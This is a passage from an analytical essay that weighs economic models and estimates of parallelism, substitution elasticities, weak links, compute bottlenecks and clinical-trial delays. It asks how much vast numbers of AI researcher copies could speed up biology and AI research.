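Published values of λ run from about 0.1 to above 1. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates between 0.1 and 0.56, several of them from equations that predict patents. At λ = 0.2, a thousand researchers do only about four times as much work as one. That is hard to believe of any laboratory, so these studies may measure something narrower, such as how the number of patents responds to a modest change in spending.

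Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. The estimate is imprecise because research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three. If λ is positive, the data still determine the ratio of λ to β, which is about 0.25. That ratio is enough to forecast the effect of a research population that grows steadily for decades. It doesn't help much with millions of researchers who arrive at once, because their immediate effect depends on λ alone.

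The same researchers got a clearer estimate from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day and found a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of what AI copies would do, since it counts experiments run in parallel rather than employees. But it covers only one program, and the researchers warn that developers may run more tests when the work looks promising, which would distort the result in either direction.

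Forecasters mostly assume a value for the exponent on the number of workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in estimating more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, though its authors say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for any figure. It considers replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times faster. In its model, which gives half the weight to computing power for experiments, the thirtyfold increase in numbers makes software progress 2.8 times faster and the thirtyfold increase in speed makes it 5.5 times faster. Together, the two changes provide 900 times as much thinking and make progress 15 times faster.

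| Source | Basis | λ | A million copies at human speed count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | assumption | 0.75 | 32,000 researchers |
| Forethought | assumption | 0.6 | 4,000 |
| Erdil and colleagues | tests of one chess program | 0.39 | 220 |
| Sequeira and Neves | average of published studies | 0.2 | 16 |

All the measured values of λ come from human research, and copies differ from people in some ways that raise λ and others that lower it. When a field expands, the new recruits may be less able than the people already there, which makes adding researchers look less useful than it is. Copies avoid this problem because they are all equally able. But they also share the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually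 be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says AI teams are much less varied today.

Variety matters because much research is a search in which most attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For ideas with a one-in-ten chance, 44 attempts make success 99% likely, and further attempts add almost nothing. For ideas with a one-in-ten-thousand chance, reaching 99% takes about 46,000 attempts. Very large populations are therefore most useful for ideas that are unlikely to work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) reached a similar conclusion about Air Force projects: running rival approaches in parallel is most worthwhile in the early, inexpensive stages of development and when the advance sought is large. The formula assumes independent attempts, though,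 so if every copy has the same idea, 46,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

Trammell proposes settling the question by experiment. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, and find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way.

### Communication

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then of their operating system, OS/360. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on software projects, he argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to talk to one another, as in picking cotton. Otherwise each newcomer needs training, and the total training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. The effort of coordination can rise much faster, because n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Sixteen workers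 form 120 pairs, 950 form about 450,000, and a million form about 500 billion.

Brooks describes a project that should take three people four months. The first month's work takes two months, so the manager adds two people to catch up. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses three unplanned person-months. At the end of the third month, the project is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks summarized this in a law he admitted was a gross oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

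Organisations avoid most of these links by limiting who talks to whom. If 950 workers form 95 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from about 450,000 to about 8,700. A strict hierarchy, in which each worker reports to one superior, needs even fewer. With ten subordinates per manager, six levels of management are enough for a million workers. But a discovery at the bottom may have to pass through half a dozen summaries to reach someone who needs it, and each summary can drop the important detail. Modular design, in which teams agree on how their parts will connect and then work separately, also reduces communication. Someone has to choose the modules first, which is sequential work and is hard in research, where people often learn how a problem divides only by solving it.

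Copies avoid much of the training that new human workers need. Trammell notes that a new instance can start with the same weights and context as the existing ones, and can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. This nearly eliminates the month that Brooks's experienced worker spent on training. Forethought speculates that copies could also exchange their internal numerical states directly, which would be faster and more precise than language, and guesses that better coordination of this kind might make learning three to ten times as efficient.

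Neither saving removes the work of reading. If 950 agents each write a 1,000-token report and all of them read every report, each must read 950,000 tokens, about as much as a current model can hold in one session. Together they process about 900 million tokens to share one round of short reports. Large groups of copies therefore still need hierarchy, or some way of choosing what to read, and they lose information as human organisations do.

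### The compressed 21st century

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years depends on his estimate that biology makes roughly one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. They are usually tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, CRISPR, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so scientists can work on many at once. Ten a year for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as people would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years.

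Biology as a whole speeds up as much as its tools only under an extra assumption. Suppose tools account for half of progress and arrive ten times faster. If the other half continues at its old pace, biology advances 5.5 times faster. If the other half must follow the tools in sequence, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 1.8 times. Amodei justifies a larger speedup by saying that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the tools, and by supposing that AI does almost all of a biologist's job.

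Amodei expects millions of geniuses to speed up research only ten times because experiments take a fixed time and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times, since some things cannot be deduced. Suppose a project needs six experiments, each lasting four months and designed from the results of the one before. Because of this serial dependence, the experiments take two years however many copies plan them. If people needed another two months of analysis and planning for each experiment, their project would take three years, so copies that think instantly would save a third of the time.

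The two years could be shortened. Better-designed experiments might each reveal more, so that three rounds would be enough, and a test on cells might replace a slower one on animals. Copies could also start later experiments before the earlier results are known. If each experiment has three possible outcomes and each outcome calls for a different next step, a laboratory could run every branch at once and finish in four months, but it would need 364 experiments instead of six. The extra experiments would require more animals, equipment and staff, which may be as scarce as time. This approach also fails when an experiment needs something the previous one produced, such as a new strain of mouse.

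In the essay, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. Serial dependence explains the difference because it delays the first results. A country of geniuses can run any number of two-year projects side by side, but none of them delivers anything in the first year.

Amodei allows about another year to take a drug through trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he attributes much of the usual slowness to the difficulty of measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. Two years of experiments and one of trials make three years for each generation of treatments, so one to three complete generations fit into five to ten years, compared with dozens in a century. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many of the next century's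 discoveries need earlier ones first. Amodei says that "many, perhaps most" are independent, based on his general experience as a biologist. The tools on his own list are less independent than that suggests. Optogenetics, for example, requires researchers to put a foreign gene into neurons, which was impossible before gene transfer techniques existed.

Fixed delays also limit how fast AI can improve AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth accelerates while machines take over from human researchers and shorten each round of improvement. If each round takes some minimum time, growth then settles into a fast but steady exponential until the technology approaches its limits.

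Duplicated effort matters less to the biological forecast than waiting does. Suppose 10,000 people now do the kind of work that leads to major tools. A million copies working at ten times human speed would supply 100 times as much effective effort if λ is 0.5, and 25 times as much if λ is 0.2. Both are well above the tenfold rate Amodei predicts. But the human workforce would also have grown over the century he wants to compress. US research effort grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, and at that rate it would increase about 150-fold in a century.

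### Would more geniuses make more discoveries?

The argument so far assumes that a lack of ingenuity is what limits major discoveries. Amodei gives three reasons to believe this. One is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. But success also brings money, equipment and the best students, so a researcher's second discovery is partly a result of the first. If skill is the explanation, it is stronger evidence that each copy must be exceptionally good than that there must be millions of them.

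He also argues that scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier, and CRISPR is his main example. He writes that this part of the bacterial immune system had been known since the 1980s, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes. In 1987, however, researchers had found only a set of strange repeated DNA sequences whose purpose nobody knew. Several groups reported in 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, and experiments on bacteria confirmed only in 2007 that these stretches provided immunity. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct the system's cutting enzyme to a DNA sequence of their choice.

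Only about five of the 25 years therefore passed between learning that CRISPR was an immune system and repurposing it. For most of the other 20, researchers didn't know what the sequences did, and the clue came from databases of viral DNA that barely existed in 1987. A genius in 1990 could have guessed the function and run experiments, and thousands of geniuses might well have found it sooner. Still, some of the delay was serial, because cheap sequencing had to come before the insight.

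Amodei's other example of delay, the mRNA vaccine, involved a researcher who struggled for years to get support. Copies could help in such cases by pursuing unpopular ideas with few resources, provided they do not all dismiss the same ideas as hopeless. But the example benefits from hindsight, since people remember the neglected ideas that worked. The case for a tenfold rate depends on how many neglected ideas would have failed for each one that succeeded.

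His remaining reason is that successful projects are often small and improvised, so ingenuity seems to matter more than concentrated resources. That fits the discovery of CRISPR but not genome sequencing, which is also on his list. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and cost about 3 billion dollars, and making sequencing cheap took years of further engineering. Even CRISPR, as he says, has needed constant improvement since its invention to cut in the right place and reach the right cells, and doctors need those improvements to use it safely.

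## Economic models and estimates of bottlenecks

Amodei believes that more brilliant scientists would speed up major discoveries, but not that brilliance speeds up everything. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to separate the two cases. The marginal return to a factor of production, such as land, labor or machinery, is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other factors stay the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so another pilot is of little use once it has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to consider the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

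If the returns are low, something other than intelligence is scarce. Amodei offers a list of five candidates, which he describes as a guess:

1. **Speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and hardware, other people and existing software also take time to respond.
2. **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
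3. **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
4. **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow many things down. Amodei's examples of technologies that work well but have suffered from regulation or misplaced fear are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
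5. **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen. He thinks other factors will heavily constrain intelligence at first, but that over time it "increasingly routes around" them, with only physical law being absolute. The copies might build instruments to collect missing data, or help set up jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials. But getting around one bottleneck often means running into another. The Large Hadron Collider, the biggest accelerator so far, took ten years and billions of dollars to build, and cleverer physicists would still have needed the tunnel and the magnets.

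### A formula for planes and pilots

Economists have a standard way to write down how far one input can make up for another. Let L be AI labor, K everything else that the work needs, and Y the output:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how important K is. The exponent ρ sets how easily the two inputs replace each other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other inputs, a cost-minimizing firm will use σ% more of the others per worker. The function is called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same however much of each input the firm uses.

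When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) × K, which doesn't depend on L. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that K and L both start at 1, so that output also starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labor can only double output, and if σ is 0.8, it can raise output 16-fold. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), and output has no ceiling as L grows.

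| AI labor multiplied by | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.8 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| no limit | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

The same formula gives the marginal return to intelligence. At σ = 0.5, adding 1% more labor raises output by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after labor has grown tenfold.

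The question is hard to settle with data because a tenfold increase in labor, shown in the table's first row, gives fairly similar results whatever σ is, while a millionfold increase gives results that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A country of geniuses belongs near the bottom of the table, and there is hardly any evidence from firms or industries for the rows below the first.

The ceiling is also proportional to K. If the copies learn to get twice as much information out of each experiment, K in effect doubles, and so does the ceiling. Amodei's claim that intelligence can find ways around bottlenecks corresponds to this kind of increase in K. Two people can therefore agree about σ and still reach opposite conclusions if one treats K as fixed and the other expects intelligence to raise its effective value.

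### Weak links

When σ is below 1, any one of an economy's thousands of inputs can hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to explain such "weak links". Cold weather had made the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, brittle enough to leak, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Michael Kremer developed the idea of weak links into a theory of economic development in 1993.

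In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which machines do some tasks, people do the others, and all the tasks are essential. As machines make some goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with farm products, and the tasks that improve slowly make up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the model can produce steady growth forever, with workers still earning about two-thirds of all income while doing a vanishing share of the tasks. Computing speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

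The three economists considered superintelligence by splitting the economy into cognitive and physical tasks and letting ability at the cognitive ones rise without limit. As long as physical tasks remain essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the superintelligence also makes invention in physical technology much faster. Amodei relies on this step, but the economists doubt it for two reasons. Good ideas may get harder to find as technology advances, and greater intelligence can't increase the number left to find. Some essential technologies are also close to natural limits. A power plant, for example, can never convert more heat into electricity than the laws of thermodynamics allow.

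The most detailed attempt to put numbers on weak links is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a set of tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In one calculation, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Tasks that a remote worker with a computer could do, which are close to Amodei's definition of powerful AI, are estimated to make up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity at all of them would raise output by just under a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of all work without limit, output would be only 3.6 times higher.

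These results depend heavily on σ. For the same third of the economy, output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out research, where a country of geniuses would probably matter most, so Jones and Tonetti built a second model in which automation speeds up the production of ideas and ideas speed up automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

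The historical half of Jones and Tonetti's work supports the general idea better than the exact numbers. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, because weak links would soon have limited the gains from improving existing machines. But nobody has records of which tasks were automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

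Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Many optimists accept the formula but think that general-purpose AI, unlike a tractor or a spreadsheet, will take over the remaining tasks quickly, and that once no weak links remain, σ no longer matters. Bayesian Investor makes this argument in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth also explodes in the Jones and Tonetti model once machines can do everything. The forecasts differ on how long the last few tasks will take to automate, and the history of earlier machines is a poor guide to that if AI can learn new tasks without anyone designing a new machine for each.

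Part of the gap also comes from measuring different things. Amodei's forecast for medicine is about diseases, and a cure for Alzheimer's would change millions of lives but add little to national output. A "compressed 21st century" in biology could therefore happen while the economy grows at 3%.

Weak links may limit the benefits of a country of geniuses more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain only as strong as its weakest link is also easy to break. Building an economy requires strengthening nearly all the links, while someone who wants to do harm, for instance by hacking the financial system, needs to damage only one. A country of geniuses could therefore alarm national security officials years before it noticeably raises economic growth.

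### Computing power and AI research

Forecasts depend most on weak links in AI research, because AI copies that improve the model they run on could remove other bottlenecks sooner. This research needs chips for experiments, though not cells, patients or laboratories, and it is unclear whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first paper to estimate σ between research labor and computing power at leading AI companies. In the growth equation used earlier, λ measures how well research parallelizes and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. According to the paper, if σ is above 1, progress can explode on fixed hardware if λ is greater than β. The evidence on whether λ is greater is mixed. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms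 improve, and in that case human researchers alone would have been enough to set it off.

Their method is to watch what companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so if the two replace each other easily, companies should have moved strongly towards computing. The equation they fit is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research computing, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of computing. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got a σ of 2.58. That makes labor and computing good substitutes, and a software-driven explosion at least possible.

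They then tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Training runs have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

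The second result depends heavily on one assumption. No company publishes how much computing it spends on research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their second equation holds training computing fixed, which then fixes research computing too, so the estimate reflects only whether staff numbers moved with relative prices. They acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first result also has problems, because they had to estimate many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources, and the data come from only four companies.

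Before those numbers existed, the argument ran on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI had pointed to a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If that held for AI research, unlimited researchers could make progress at most about six times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling:

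- Factory studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes about twofold, and a country of geniuses would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed, at the median, that if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company, progress would be six times faster.
- Over longer periods σ tends to come out higher, because firms redesign their methods to use whatever is plentiful. Copies that think quickly might manage that in days or weeks.
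- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so K grows along with L.

The last argument is the most important because it implies that the copies could ease their own bottleneck. The usual objection is that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs outgrew the supply of chips and the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments.

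That reply shows that the number of near-frontier experiments isn't a hard limit, but total computing power grew enormously over the same ten years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that past estimates of software progress may include gains that only growing computing power made possible. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains at high computing power but small ones at low computing power. Nobody has yet observed how algorithms progress when computing power stops growing.

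Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, which implies a maximum speed of at least 32 times the current pace. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in research labor speeds up progress about 10 times at the low end of that range and 32 times at the high end, so the choice of σ matters fairly soon, although Davidson says it makes little difference early on. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that software could make training 100,000 times more effective within a year on unchanged hardware. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

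| Estimate | Inputs compared | σ | Output with unlimited labor, if both inputs start with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | tasks across the economy (assumed) | 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| Figure cited by Epoch AI | labor and capital in US manufacturing | 0.7 | 5 to 6 times |
| Davidson's best guess | research labor and computing power | 0.83 to 1 | 32 times to no limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, first version | research labor and computing power | 2.58 | no limit |
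| Whitfill and Wu, second version | research labor and large experiments | about 0 | no gain |

### Estimates from 2026

A more recent paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. It adds two effects. The first is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which past studies put well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of its two steps, so weakness in either reduces it. If the two effects sum to more than 1, progress accelerates without growth in people or chips.

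One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The rough estimate for the period since coding agents became available is 9%. This figure has been rising, and the analysis does not rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

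The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and converting such reports into research output again requires an assumption about substitution. METR (2026) worked through this for individual researchers, treating code as one input and all their other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments, as the other. In the formula above, a researcher with ten times as much code gets 3.2 times as much done if σ is 1 and 1.8 times as much if σ is 0.5.

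Cunningham and colleagues list several ways the loop could weaken. AI might be good at only some parts of research, leaving people as the bottleneck. Experiments, data, or chips for training and running models might run short. AI systems might also become excellent at optimizing AI benchmarks without improving much at other work, in which case the loop could run very quickly inside an AI company without helping cancer research. However, a growing economy pays for more chips and data, so bottlenecks that look fixed over one year may ease over ten.

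They left research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, for later. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, includes it and gets more optimistic results. If AI does all the research, progress sustains itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, almost regardless of how a company divides its money between experiments and AI researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for values in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

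That last condition looks hard to meet. Dean projected that a leading company in late 2027 would use 35% of its chips for experiments and 6% to run AI researchers. If the company split two-thirds of its research budget between the two in that ratio and spent the rest on people, experiments would take about 57% of the budget. On these numbers, the loop would close only if AI replaced human researchers entirely.

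*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency gives more AI research labor for the same computing power, and greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The paper's model assumes that the tasks are complements (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1), so the tasks that only people can do soon limit the gains from efficiency alone. Under that assumption, millions of extra copies help less than an AI that can do something its predecessor could not. The model deliberately leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

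Experiments inside AI companies could narrow the range of estimates for σ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's method, which can't distinguish whether companies bought more chips because they were cheap or because research was going well. Companies would have to publish the results and accept that some teams would have too few chips for a while.

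### Institutions and ordinary work

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he argues that human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints will limit progress more than Amodei supposes. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei had already named Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the worry that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, though Amodei doubts that either fully holds that view. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, particularly if they could also act, for example by directing human teams.

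The two men therefore disagree about the size of one item on Amodei's list, human constraints. Unlike the other four constraints, these are ones over which greater intelligence has little obvious power. It can design experiments that yield more information, but it can't necessarily persuade a legislature, and many of the people who gain from an existing rule understand it perfectly well. Amodei's suggestions, such as reforming the trial system or creating friendlier jurisdictions, need the consent of the institutions that cause the delay. He adds the further constraint that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to get around the human ones.

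Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, then researchers at Epoch AI, objected to the "country of geniuses" image in a podcast comparing their forecasts. Barnett called it a little misleading because he expects most of the value of AI to come from ordinary labor across the whole economy, such as extracting resources, manufacturing, organizing work and maintaining things. He noted that society spends only a small fraction of its income on biologists. Erdil made a similar point about mathematicians. Technology depends on mathematics, he said, but also has perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone would not produce a flood of inventions.

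They discussed the counterargument that research is worth far more than researchers earn because everybody benefits from it. Erdil found so large a gap implausible. Barnett added that even if the gap is that large, an AI company could not collect most of the benefit and so would not assign most of its chips to biology. Economists have generally found that research is worth considerably more to society than to whoever pays for it, which weakens Erdil's point. Barnett's point holds up better, but it concerns how companies will choose to use the copies, not what the copies could achieve. A government or a charity could pay for copies to work on biology.

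Erdil also argued that the most economically important skills are ones nearly everyone has, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change, and that people overlook them because they are so common. He thought evolution had probably refined these skills for so long that they would be harder to automate than mathematics, an argument known as Moravec's paradox. His evidence was that Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, but agents have become much better since. The economic argument for bottlenecks does not depend on agents lacking these skills, because even a very capable agent can't rewire a building from a datacenter.

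Amodei partly agrees. He applies the weak-links argument to the labor market, writing that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will grow to employ nearly everyone. He thinks this will hold for a while, perhaps even a little past the arrival of the country of geniuses, but will stop as AI becomes cheap and good at everything. In 2024 he also expected AI that improves AI to have a smaller effect than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it.

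Amodei makes a stronger defence for biology. Many biologists think of AI as a way to analyse data, and object that it can't make bad data good. Amodei answers that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new ways to measure things. Sequencing and better microscopes have relieved shortages of data before, and in the formula they count as additions to K. Whether the copies can increase K quickly enough is a separate question for each field.

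### Clinical trials

Drug testing involves nearly all of Amodei's limiting factors. How quickly patients respond depends on their disease, human biology is too complicated to predict, and regulators decide what counts as proof. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large study to tell whether it does more good than harm. Amodei expects a drug that works very well to pass testing much faster.

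The statistics support him. Suppose half of the patients with some cancer survive for a year. By the usual standards of proof, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to detect a drug that raises this to 55%, but only about 20 in each group to detect one that raises it to 90%. Doubling the improvement cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. If hospitals can recruit 100 patients a month, the first trial takes two and a half years to fill and another year to finish, while the second takes a little over a year in all.

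A better drug can't shorten that last year, because researchers have to wait to see who is alive at the end of it. Nor does a better drug make rare harms easier to rule out. To be 95% confident that a side effect strikes fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a single case. Regulators may accept the uncertainty for a deadly cancer, but they are much less likely to accept it for a drug that healthy people would take for decades. Several of the advances that Amodei forecasts, such as preventing Alzheimer's and slowing ageing, would involve drugs of that kind.

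The COVID vaccines are a good test of how much time intelligence can save. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Manufacturing, testing and review took up almost all of those eleven months, so greater intelligence at the design stage would have saved less than a week. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine.

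The vaccine also had advantages that a normal drug lacks. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether it worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that they would usually run one after another, and the virus was so widespread that volunteers caught it quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had over 40,000 participants, and its main result rested on 170 cases of COVID, 162 of them in the placebo group. Regulators first authorized the vaccine for emergency use, and full American approval came only in August 2021. The human constraints can therefore be loosened, but in this case fear of a pandemic loosened them rather than ingenuity.

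A better argument for the geniuses is that they could choose better drugs to test, which would help even if no trial went faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so most of the patients, doctors and money go to testing things that don't work. If better choices raised the success rate to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Amodei hopes for something like this, suggesting that AI could develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict much more accurately what will happen in people. Someone would still have to check those models against results from human trials, so the improvement would probably build up over several rounds of drugs.

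Ageing is the hardest case, because the outcome takes decades to appear. Amodei thinks the most important thing missing may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing. To validate one, researchers have to show that people whose marker improves live longer. Blood samples that long-running studies stored decades ago could show which markers predict a long life, but not whether a new drug that improves a marker also postpones death. Amodei concedes that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within his five to ten years, people might not know it yet.

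## Tests of single models as scientists

The formulas for parallel work and bottlenecks assume that each copy can do the research, so how good a scientist each copy is also matters. Evidence on this has accumulated quickly since 2025, mostly from mathematics and AI research.

### "Yes-men on servers"

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, answered Amodei's essay in March 2025 with a blog post, *The Einstein AI Model*. He predicted that current training would yield "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been a top student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. He concluded that exams reward answers somebody already knows, while great scientists question what textbooks and experts agree on. AI developers train and test their models much as schools teach and test students. An Einstein in a datacenter, he wrote, would have to "ask questions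 nobody else has thought of or dared to ask".

Wolf agrees with Amodei that rare breakthroughs drive science, and both use CRISPR as an example, but they disagree about why breakthroughs are rare. Amodei blames a shortage of talent, which better models would relieve. Wolf thinks few people are willing to doubt what their field believes, and he sees no reason why models should become more willing to do so as they get better at exams. He expected AI to produce elegant proofs, but said in advance that these would not change his mind because he did not count them as paradigm shifts. *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he explained this with the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go brilliantly in 2016, but inventing a game that good is harder, and Wolf compares this to asking an original scientific question. He said the answer is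 often quite obvious once someone has asked the question.

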